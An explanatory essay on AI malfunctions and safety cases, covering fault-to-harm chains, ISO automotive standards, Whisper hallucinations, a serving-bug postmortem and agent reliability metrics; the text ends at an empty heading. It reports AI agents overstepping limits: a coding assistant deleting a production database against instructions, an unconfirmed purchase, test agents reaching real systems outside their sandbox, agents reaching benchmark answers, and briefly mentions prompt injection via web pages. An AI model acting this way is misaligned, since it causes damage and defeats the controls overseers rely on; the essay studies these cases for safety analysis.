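# AI malfunctions in high-risk settings and how safety cases should treat them

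## What counts as a malfunction, and what is a safety case?

In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody meant to hurt her, but the car failed at its intended task of driving safely on a public road.

An AI *malfunction*, as used here, happens when an AI system does not do what its users rely on it to do and no one intends harm. Hospitals, carmakers and industrial plants now use AI where a malfunction can injure or kill people. Safety engineering, the discipline that deals with such accidents, is much older than modern AI. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces it to about 1950 and the risks of space flight and some military technology. In many industries, safety engineers now present their conclusions in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe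 enough for a given use in a given operating context. The *operating context* is the people, equipment, environment and procedures around the system, and the limits on its use. Developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to use safety cases too, but mostly to address a different concern, that a model might be able to help someone do great harm.

### From fault to harm

In everyday speech, "failure" can mean the cause of an accident, the moment when things go wrong, or the result. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates these meanings, using a vocabulary that computer scientists had been developing since 1980. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed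 cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years until some input activates them. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it or a second component supplies the right one.

Safety engineers add two more links, hazard and harm. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. *Harm* is the injury, which a hazard causes only in unlucky circumstances.

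The International Organization for Standardization has an example that shows the chain well. In its standard for road vehicles, ISO (2022) describes an automatic emergency braking system that takes a road sign for a car ahead. With a few details filled in, the chain runs like this:

- **Fault:** the image classifier cannot tell certain signs from the back of a vehicle. On roads without such signs, the fault is dormant.
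- **Error:** the car comes upon one of these signs on a highway, and its internal picture of the road now contains a vehicle that is not there.
- **Failure:** the brakes come on.
- **Hazard:** a car is slowing sharply in fast traffic for no reason that other drivers can see.
- **Harm:** the driver behind cannot stop in time. On an empty road there would be none.

The chain also repeats from one level to the next because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft the medication list for each patient going home, and a pharmacist checks the list. If the model writes 10 mg where the record has 1 mg, the model has failed, but for the hospital the wrong figure is so far only a fault in its discharge process. The pharmacist may correct it before the patient gets the list. If she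 misses it, the patient goes home with a wrong dose on the list, which is the hazard, and harm follows if he takes it. Whether the AI failed and whether anyone was in danger are therefore separate questions, and a good deal of confusion about AI accidents comes from treating them as one.

### Broken parts, and functions that were never good enough

Nothing in the braking example is broken. The camera works, the chip computes every multiplication correctly and the code runs as its programmers wrote it. Traditional safety engineering offered little guidance for such a case because, as McDermid and colleagues note, it concentrated on failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe.

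Carmakers now use two standards side by side. The older one, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor, a flipped bit in memory, or a software bug. It assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with what happens when the vehicle departs from it. The newer one, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), does not make that assumption. It covers how to avoid unreasonable risk from *functional insufficiencies*, in which a system works as built but not well enough for the situation.

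ISO divides these insufficiencies into gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody thought to include, and shortfalls in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. Neither does damage until a *triggering condition*, a particular feature of the scene, activates it. ISO assigns the insufficiencies of AI algorithms to this newer standard and notes that poor perception, lack of robustness and unexpected decisions matter especially for functions that use machine learning.

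This is because developers have no written rule to check such a system against, as they would with an ordinary program. They can't write a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so they train a pedestrian detector on many labelled pictures until it does well on them. When the detector then misses a person in an odd pose, it has often broken no line of its specification and has no faulty part to replace. AI systems also suffer from dead sensors and ordinary bugs, but most of what people call AI errors are insufficiencies.

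This makes the word "malfunction" somewhat hard to apply. In ISO 26262, "malfunctioning behaviour" is tied to faults. The committee behind the newer standard evidently saw the difficulty, because it adopted the older definition of a hazard but replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". It also conceded that insufficiencies could be seen as a kind of systematic fault, but kept them separate because they call for different remedies. The wider usage, in which a malfunction covers both broken parts and functions that were never good enough, has support from Avižienis and colleagues, who list "malfunction" among the words for particular kinds of failure. They judge failure by what a system is for, not by its specification. A service can meet its specification fully and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was at fault. They accept that, on this view, failures can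 be subjective and disputed, and that people may recognise a failure only by its consequences.

A malfunction can involve misuse if no one intends harm. A driver who falls asleep while a highway assistant steers is misusing the car, and ISO counts this as reasonably foreseeable misuse that engineers have to plan for. In one ISO example, a crash happens only if the steering function follows a wrong path while the driver is not watching and the camera that monitors the driver fails to detect the inattention. No one intends this crash, so it counts as a malfunction. Harm from someone tampering with the system or using it to cause harm does not.

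### Why capability is the wrong place to look

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI usually begin with *capability*, meaning what tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them, at its best or on average. A *dangerous capability* is one that could enable large-scale harm if someone used it, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. To assess that danger, researchers ask what the worst thing the system can do is.

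The danger from a malfunction depends on what people rely on the system for. The language model in the invented hospital could be the same one that students use to tidy their essays, but a wrong figure on a discharge list can lead to a patient's death, while in an essay it loses the student a mark. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, it mainly endangers the workers who service it, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near.

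To say that malfunctions are "not caused by capability" means that the danger comes from people depending on a system for something it does not do well enough, rather than from any harmful ability the system has. A lack of ability is still often the fault at the start of the chain. The braking system mistook a sign for a car because it could not tell the two apart, and ISO defines a performance insufficiency as a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour. But a lack of ability cannot be the whole cause, because every system lacks countless abilities and almost none of these gaps hurts anybody. For example, a chess program's inability to read X-rays harms no patient unless a hospital relies on it to read them.

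The difference affects how the risk can be lowered. If a model can help someone make a weapon, its developer can make people safer by removing that ability. Making a braking system less capable makes it more dangerous, so the way to lower the risk is to improve the system or depend on it less. An *inability argument*, which holds that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm in question, therefore does not carry over to malfunctions. Proof that a model cannot design a virus does not show that it will get drug doses right, and proof that it cannot get doses right would be a reason not to use it on a hospital ward.

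A more useful quantity for malfunctions is *reliability*, the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Suppose the hospital will accept at most 1 severe error reaching a patient per 10,000 lists. Purely for illustration, assume also that the model makes a severe mistake in 1 of every 200 drafts and that the pharmacist catches 98% of these mistakes. Of 10,000 drafts, 50 then contain a severe mistake and 1 gets past the pharmacist, so the hospital just meets its target. If it drops the check to save time, all 50 get through, even though the model's capability and reliability have not changed.

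Reliability also differs from safety. Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as the continuity of correct service and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences. A car that fails to start, for example, is unreliable but harms no one.

### Malfunctions among the risks of AI

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the emerging risks of *general-purpose models* into three groups. Developers build these models, such as large language models, without a single final use in mind. The first group is *malicious use*, in which people use AI for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons. The second is *malfunctions*. The third is *systemic risks*, which arise from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, such as effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

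The middle group covers two different problems. One is unreliability, as when a system invents a legal precedent or misclassifies an image because the lighting has changed. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that. Loss of control therefore depends on what AI systems become able to do, which makes it a capability question of the kind described above and a separate subject from reliability. Reliability failures are malfunctions in the ordinary sense, and they already cause harm without needing such capabilities.

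Malfunctions are harder to distinguish from malicious use in a real incident than in principle. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that make an AI agent reading it act against its own user. To the user, this looks like any other failure, but Bengio and colleagues treat it separately because someone caused it deliberately.

### The safety case

For a long time, regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly told companies which design rules to follow. Critics objected that a company could comply with the rules without ever working out how its own plant might fail. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the alternative, the safety case, to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goal, and the organisation that builds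 or runs the system chooses how to meet it and has to show that its methods are good enough. That organisation knows its system best, and detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing industry.

Further accidents led other British industries to adopt safety cases. Offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha platform explosion in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire in 1987 and the Clapham accident a year later. High-rise housing is the most recent, following the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. The defence, aerospace and self-driving car industries also use safety cases. There is little solid evidence that safety cases make an industry safer.

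*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The *scope* specifies the system and conditions the case covers, including which later changes would require a new case. The *objective* states what "safe enough" means. The *argument* breaks that objective into smaller claims that, if all true, imply the system meets it. The *evidence* supports those claims. The paper illustrates the parts with a sketch for a general-purpose model, but does not claim the sketch would be sufficient. The invented hospital shows how the same parts might look for a single use.

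| Part | General-purpose model, as Buhl and colleagues sketch it | Discharge lists in the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A model that anyone with a free online account can use; a new case once its capabilities have grown by a set margin | One version of the model, on named wards, with a pharmacist checking every list |
| Objective | A probability below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths | At most 1 severe error reaching a patient per 10,000 lists |
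| Argument | The model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if it attempted to | The model seldom errs severely, and the pharmacist catches nearly all the errors it does make |
| Evidence | Capability evaluations, reports from outside testers, forecasts of later improvement | Drafts compared with specialists' lists, records of pharmacists' corrections, incident reports |

A safety case, unlike a file of test results, includes an argument that the system is safe enough. A developer who writes "we tested the system with the best available methods" has described a process but hasn't explained why those tests show that the outcome will be acceptable. Whoever makes the case bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. Good practice also requires keeping the case up to date once the system is in use, since experience may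 contradict its assumptions.

The two columns of the table cover very different kinds of argument, and most work on advanced AI has followed the first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in 2024 that its safety case research would focus on loss of control and autonomy. It considered arguments from capability evaluations sufficient for the most severe risks from models of that time. Habli and colleagues observe that such cases examine a model's capabilities apart from any particular setting in which it is used, unlike earlier safety cases for AI. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that safety cases may also need arguments about system failure in high-risk contexts, but leave these aside because developers' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities.

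A hospital that uses such a model for its discharge lists might therefore receive a careful argument that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but nothing about wrong doses. Should the *developer* (the organisation that built the model) supply the missing argument, should the *deployer* (the organisation that put it to use), or should each supply part of it?

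## In what ways do deployed AI systems fail?

Where a malfunction starts strongly affects whether a developer or a deployer can take responsibility for it. A wrong dose on a discharge list could start in the model's training data, in the software that runs the model on the developer's servers, or in a recently reorganised hospital database. The seven mechanisms below start in different places, and ordinary testing misses them for different reasons.

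### Unfamiliar inputs and misleading cues

A machine-learning model learns statistical patterns from its training examples, and these patterns are not guaranteed to hold for other kinds of input. When they don't, the model still gives an answer in the same form as a correct one. The model may also have learned the wrong pattern. For instance, a model trained on chest X-rays might learn to recognise the portable scanner used for the sickest patients instead of the disease. Developers often take their test images from the same hospitals as the training images, so this shortcut also works in testing.

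Speech recognition is a well-measured example of failure on unfamiliar input. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and with a control group. Speech datasets contain few people with aphasia. The usual measure of accuracy is the *word error rate*, (S + I + D) / N, where S, I and D are the numbers of words the system substitutes, inserts and deletes, and N is the number of words the person said. Across the six services, the rate averaged 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia. It was 31% for the most severe type, which only 12 speakers had.

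A single average over all speakers hides this spread and can mislead a buyer about which product to choose. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, came third of the six for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap, since halting speech is probably harder for any listener. But Mei and colleagues had to avoid Microsoft's default setting because it stopped transcribing during long pauses, which looks like a design flaw. That setting may suit most speakers, but it cuts off the rest of the sentence for someone who needs ten seconds to find a word.

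### Invented content

A large language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing one that is likely to follow the text so far. This procedure does not ensure that the result is true. When the input contains little relevant information, the model still produces a fluent sentence, which AI researchers call a *hallucination*. Some speech recognisers appear to work similarly, and they can also hallucinate.

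*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a test from spring 2023 in which Whisper transcribed 13,140 short clips of people with and without aphasia. In 1.4% of the clips, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken. One person said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. In a transcript about Cinderella's dance with the prince, it inserted thanks to the audience for watching. The researchers judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful because they contained invented violence, false names, relationships or illnesses, or a false appearance of authority. They warn that in a hospital, such a transcript could list drugs that no one prescribed.

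Koenecke and colleagues suspect that long pauses partly explain Whisper's hallucinations, because they leave the model with background noise instead of speech to work from. Clips from people with aphasia were 41% non-speech, against 15% in the control group, and 1.7% of them produced hallucinations, against 1.2% of the control group's clips. The evidence for this explanation is not strong. Among people with aphasia, the clips with hallucinations were 42.4% non-speech, barely more than the 40.6% for the other clips. The researchers also found no comparable hallucinations from five rival companies' services, but they compared them only on the 187 clips where Whisper had already failed, so they would have missed any rival's failures on other clips.

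The word error rate barely reflects any of this. Suppose 1 clip in 100 gains 15 invented words. At about 16 spoken words per clip, 100 clips contain about 1,600 words, so the inventions raise the error rate by less than one percentage point. A buyer comparing scores of 7% and 8% would not guess that the second product sometimes adds false accusations of murder to its transcripts. If a recording contains no speech, N is zero and the measure is undefined.

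Whisper does worst on silent recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a later version, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of inputs without speech. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 1.4%, which comes from recordings of people talking, but the higher rate would apply to a device left running in an empty consulting room.

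### Different answers to the same input

Most language models choose each token partly by chance, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often they choose a less likely one. Even at temperature zero, when a model should always choose the most likely token, the same prompt may produce different outputs. Computers round numbers after each step of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a busy server, the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. If "1 mg" and "10 mg" are almost equally likely at some point in a draft, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one the model writes.

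Koenecke and colleagues left the temperature of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, at zero, but it still invented different text when it transcribed the same audio twice. One speaker mentioned only bread and peanut butter. In April, Whisper added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added sticks to dip in egg wash. The researchers flagged text that changed between runs as possibly invented, though this method misses any invention that appears in both runs. The runs were five days apart for people with aphasia and a month apart for the control group, so OpenAI may have changed something in between.

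A system may succeed at a task on one run and fail on another, which a test that runs each task only once can't reveal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each task several times. It scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds, and then averages over tasks. A task's score is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

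Two systems can both be right 80% of the time but differ in consistency. One that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task scores 0.36. A pharmacist working with the first could learn which kinds of list to distrust, but with the second she would have to distrust them all.

### Faults in the software around the model

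In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the software that serves the models to users. This software sends each request to a suitable server, runs the calculation on one of three makes of chip and turns the resulting probabilities into text.

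The first bug was in the routing. From 5 August, some requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers that engineers had set up for a coming version that could take much longer inputs. At first, this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, the engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic over servers, which unintentionally raised the share of misrouted requests. It peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to a wrong server, the next was likely to go there too.

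Before publishing this full account, Anthropic said in a notice that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message misrouted. The two figures are compatible because one person can make many requests. At a rate of 0.8% per request, someone who makes 50 independent requests has about a one-in-three chance of encountering the bug.

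The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. A few users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

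The third bug was in the *compiler*, the program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip. Before choosing a token, the software ranks the candidates and drops the unlikely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on TPUs it sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some of the arithmetic used 16-bit numbers and some used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the compiler bug.

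That deeper bug made a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates sometimes return completely wrong ones. It appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, and it also depended on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, it was a dormant fault until a repair activated it. Anthropic confirmed the effect on one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it on two others. It withdrew the new code on 4 and 12 September and switched to an exact method that is slightly slower.

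Anthropic had run its usual checks, which include benchmarks, safety evaluations, hands-on trials by engineers and releasing changes to a small group first. But the benchmark scores varied too much from run to run to show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated slip. The symptoms differed from platform to platform, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' complaints eventually prompted the investigation. The company has since built more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

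This is Anthropic's account of its own mistakes, but it is unusually detailed and unflattering enough to be believable. A hospital that had tested Sonnet 4 in July would have had sound results about the model, but by the end of August those results would have been a poor guide to the service it was paying for.

### Silent changes

Deliberate updates can have the same effect as accidents. A developer may replace a model with a better one under the same name, or a supplier may rename a field in a database the model uses. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability expires after such changes because it describes a configuration that no longer exists. They imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current and the technician follows it, although no single part of the system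 seems to have failed. Something similar could happen in the invented hospital if its drug database switched from milligrams to micrograms and the model kept copying the numbers.

Tests before release miss such failures because the change comes afterwards, and often no one tells the deployer. The change can be large. When Koenecke and colleagues retested Whisper in December 2023 on the 187 clips that had produced hallucinations that spring, only 12 still did. They attribute the drop to an update in late November.

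This was good news, but users also needed to know whether Whisper now failed on other clips. The researchers reran a random sample of 250 clips and found one new hallucination, on a clip that Whisper had handled correctly before. At that rate, the full set of 13,140 clips would contain about 50 new hallucinations. One case is far too little to support such an estimate, but it shows why a retest has to cover more than the known failures.

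Published audits become outdated as vendors replace the models they tested. Mei and colleagues' comparison, published in June 2026, used transcripts from October 2023, and they note that Google has since moved the model they tested to "legacy" status.

### Agents that act on live systems

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database and looking at the result of each step before choosing the next. Someone has to act on a chatbot's mistake before it affects anything else, but an agent can act on its own mistake immediately, and its later steps may build on it.

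In 2025, an AI assistant made by Replit, which sells programming tools, deleted a production database, the store of a product's live data, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite press reports of this incident and also describe a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. Both agents had done well in their makers' assessments. The prohibition in the Replit case was only an instruction, which language models usually but don't always follow. A permission setting in the database would have blocked the deletion regardless of the model's output.

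Pan and colleagues list other ways an agent's cycle of looking, planning and acting can fail. The agent may pick the wrong tool, trust an outdated note in its memory, skip a check, retry without limit or ask for help too late. Testers who grade only the final result will miss many of these failures, since an agent can reach the right answer by taking an unauthorized action. Tests also usually run on copies of systems, where a deletion does no real damage.

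Average safety scores can also hide rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's operational safety by multiplying the probability that it breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a grave violation, such as deleting a database, in 1% of tasks. Few companies would regard the two as equally safe. The researchers recognise this problem and leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results on other measures cannot mask a rare disaster.

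Nobody knows how often deployed agents fail in these ways. Registries collect incidents, but as Pan and colleagues point out, they don't record how many tasks agents completed without one, so no one can calculate a rate. In one laboratory study they cite, agents passed work down a chain of other agents. In some arrangements, longer chains got more of the work done but also led to more unauthorised actions. Most such studies are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults planted by the researchers.

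### Many users, one cause

A *common-cause failure* occurs when several systems or safeguards fail together for the same reason. AI creates many opportunities for this, since thousands of organisations may rely on the same model or the same supplier's servers. A robotaxi outage in Wuhan is one example. Each organisation tests only its own system and sees only its own failure rate. Simultaneous failures can be harder to handle than the same number spread over a year, because a hospital can ask its neighbours for help only if their systems are still working.

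Sharing can also defeat a safeguard. The invented hospital's model makes a severe mistake in 50 of every 10,000 drafts, and the pharmacist misses 2% of these, so 1 gets through. Suppose the hospital replaces her with a second copy of the model, which also caught 98% of mistakes when the hospital tried it on drafts written by doctors. The chance that both fail is

P(writer errs and checker misses) = P(writer errs) × P(checker misses, given that the writer erred).

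The trial with doctors' drafts did not measure the last term. If the writer misread an abbreviation, the checker may well misread it the same way. If it repeats even half of the writer's mistakes, 25 wrong lists reach patients instead of 1. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and they conclude that nobody should multiply the reliabilities of such agents as if they were independent.

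The shared cause may lie in how the systems were trained, which the organisations may not realise. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained two other speech recognisers, Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on transcripts produced by Whisper, so a defect in Whisper may pass into them. A clinic that used one of them to double-check Whisper would have less protection than it might expect from two separate systems.

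Using varied systems helps when they differ in the part that fails. Anthropic also offers its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and two of the three bugs of 2025 did not affect customers there. The third, a routing error, affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at Amazon and fewer than 1 in 200,000 at Google at its peak. Using a different cloud service would not have protected customers from a flaw in the model itself.

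### Two ways of sorting failures

How people classify AI failures depends on their purpose. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that people often debate the ethics of AI systems without first asking whether the systems work at all. They used case studies to sort failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures, in which a seller overstates or misrepresents what the product can do.

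Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, sort failures by where they arise in the system. Level 1 covers technical components, including the model, its data and the serving software. Level 2 covers the agent's working cycle. Level 3 covers the agent's conduct, such as acting without authorisation. Level 4 covers networks of agents and how people govern them. A serious incident may involve several levels. The mechanisms above fit the two schemes roughly as follows.

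| Failure | Raji and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs, misleading cues | After deployment | Level 1 |
| Invented content | Engineering | Level 1 |
| Different answers to the same input | No clear place | Level 1 |
| Serving faults | Engineering | Level 1 |
| Silent changes | After deployment | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Agents acting wrongly on live systems | Engineering or after deployment | Levels 2 and 3 |
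| Common cause | No clear place | Level 4, for agents that work together |
| Tasks no system could do | Impossible tasks | No clear place |
| Overstated claims | Communication | No clear place |

The newer scheme is much better on agents, which hardly existed as products in 2022. But it classifies the ways a system might fall short of its intended function, which assumes that some system could perform that function. Raji and colleagues do not make this assumption. Some tasks are impossible because they rest on a false idea, such as that a photograph can show whether a person is a criminal. Others cannot be done because the necessary information is missing.

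The hospital could easily set its model a task of the second kind. If it asks for a list of the drugs a patient actually takes, and the patient stopped taking one last month without telling anyone, no model can get the list right from the records. Asking the patient might reveal the change. Testing won't necessarily expose the problem, because if the hospital compares the model's lists with lists that specialists drew up from the same records, the two can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

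Neither scheme has a category that clearly fits unconnected customers who depend on one supplier. Level 4 comes closest, but it covers agents that pass work to each other, and two hospitals that rent the same model may have no contact.

### The boundary with misaligned behaviour

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations reported that AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached real systems outside the test. Pan and colleagues class these incidents as reliability failures because the agents operated outside the conditions the testers had specified. They look only at an agent's observable conduct and advise against treating the agent as a moral subject. Others see failures of containment, where the barriers around the test were too weak, or of alignment, where the agent pursued something its developers did not want.

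The incidents fit the wording of the definition of a malfunction used here, since the testers relied on the agents to stay inside and presumably no one intended harm. But there is good reason to treat misaligned behaviour separately, because an ordinary malfunction does not adapt to the safeguards around it. The hospital's model is no more likely to write a wrong dose on a day when the pharmacist is tired, so her past record of catching mistakes is a reasonable guide to the future. An agent that keeps looking for a way past an obstacle may find the one case that a safeguard doesn't cover, so the safeguard's past record is a much weaker guide. Greater skill would make the hospital's model safer but could make such an agent more dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues similarly limit reliability to natural variation and incidental faults, excluding deliberate attacks and value alignment.

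It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an incident was a malfunction or misalignment. Replit's assistant may have lost track of the instruction not to touch the database, which would be an ordinary malfunction, or it may have overridden the instruction to finish its task, which would be closer to misalignment. In either case, the assistant could not have damaged the database if it had lacked permission to delete live data.

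## Do more capable AI systems fail less often?

More capable AI systems fail less often in many respects. An update seems to have fixed most of Whisper's known hallucinations. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that many kinds of AI failure had become less common, but that no combination of current methods makes AI reliable enough for critical domains.

Next year's model will presumably make fewer mistakes than this year's. To judge whether that will solve the problem, a hospital needs to know not only the average error rate but also whether the remaining mistakes follow a pattern, whether there are warning signs, and how bad the worst mistake could be.

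### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure these things directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. The first, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. The second, GAIA, consists of 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly.

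Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then reworded the instructions, injected faults into a fifth of the tool calls and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated twelve measures from the results and grouped them under four headings.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
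|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, same use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without a violation, severity of violations |

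The predictability measures include calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. An agent has good *calibration* if its reported confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It has good *discrimination* if it reports more confidence on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecasts are the same for rainy and dry days. The *Brier score*, which reflects both qualities, is the average squared difference between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better.

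The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability.

### Two years of progress

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Models released in the first half of 2026 follow the same trend in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Companies have since released stronger models, and Claude Opus 4.8 came out too late for the team to test.

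Three comparisons show how large the changes are. The Gemini figures come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterpart for GPT-5.5.

| Models | Tasks | Accuracy | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
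| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

The last two columns are hard to compare because their scales differ. Even the least accurate of the 15 agents, which solved 16.7% of its tasks, scored 0.69 for overall reliability, so a good agent has little room to improve. It seems fairer to compare how much of the distance to a perfect score each gain covered. On GAIA, the newer Gemini model covered half of that distance in accuracy but only 18% in reliability. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 covered 48% in accuracy and 42% in reliability, so reliability barely lagged. The claim that reliability trails capability therefore looks strong for open-ended tasks and rather weak for structured ones. Discharge lists probably fall between the two, because they have a fixed format but draw on untidy source records.

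The reliability score depends partly on accuracy. Take an agent that always reports 90% confidence. If it succeeds on half of its tasks, its predictability score is 0.59. If it succeeds on 80% of them, the score is 0.83, although the agent is no better at recognising its own failures. The small reliability gains on GAIA are therefore more worrying than they look, because part of any gain comes from higher accuracy.

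Progress was also uneven between the dimensions. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, though Rabanser and colleagues say they tested only a limited range of disruptions. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and the effect varied widely between models. Outcome consistency stayed modest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of tackling a task.

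Discrimination is probably the weakness that matters most to a hospital, because a pharmacist with limited time would like to concentrate on the drafts in which the model has low confidence. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, discrimination has stagnated, and some of the newest models are worse than older ones. A pharmacist using a well-calibrated model with poor discrimination could know that 1 draft in 200 has a severe mistake but have no idea which one.

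The results come from only two sets of tasks, with one way of building the agent for each. The team also corrected a statistical mistake in an earlier preprint, which had given an outcome consistency of zero to every task on which an agent's results varied at all and so made agents look more erratic than they were. It also found that agents could access GAIA's answers, for example on a website that hosted a copy, and blocked the routes it found. The overall trend remained after both corrections.

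### What the consistency score rewards

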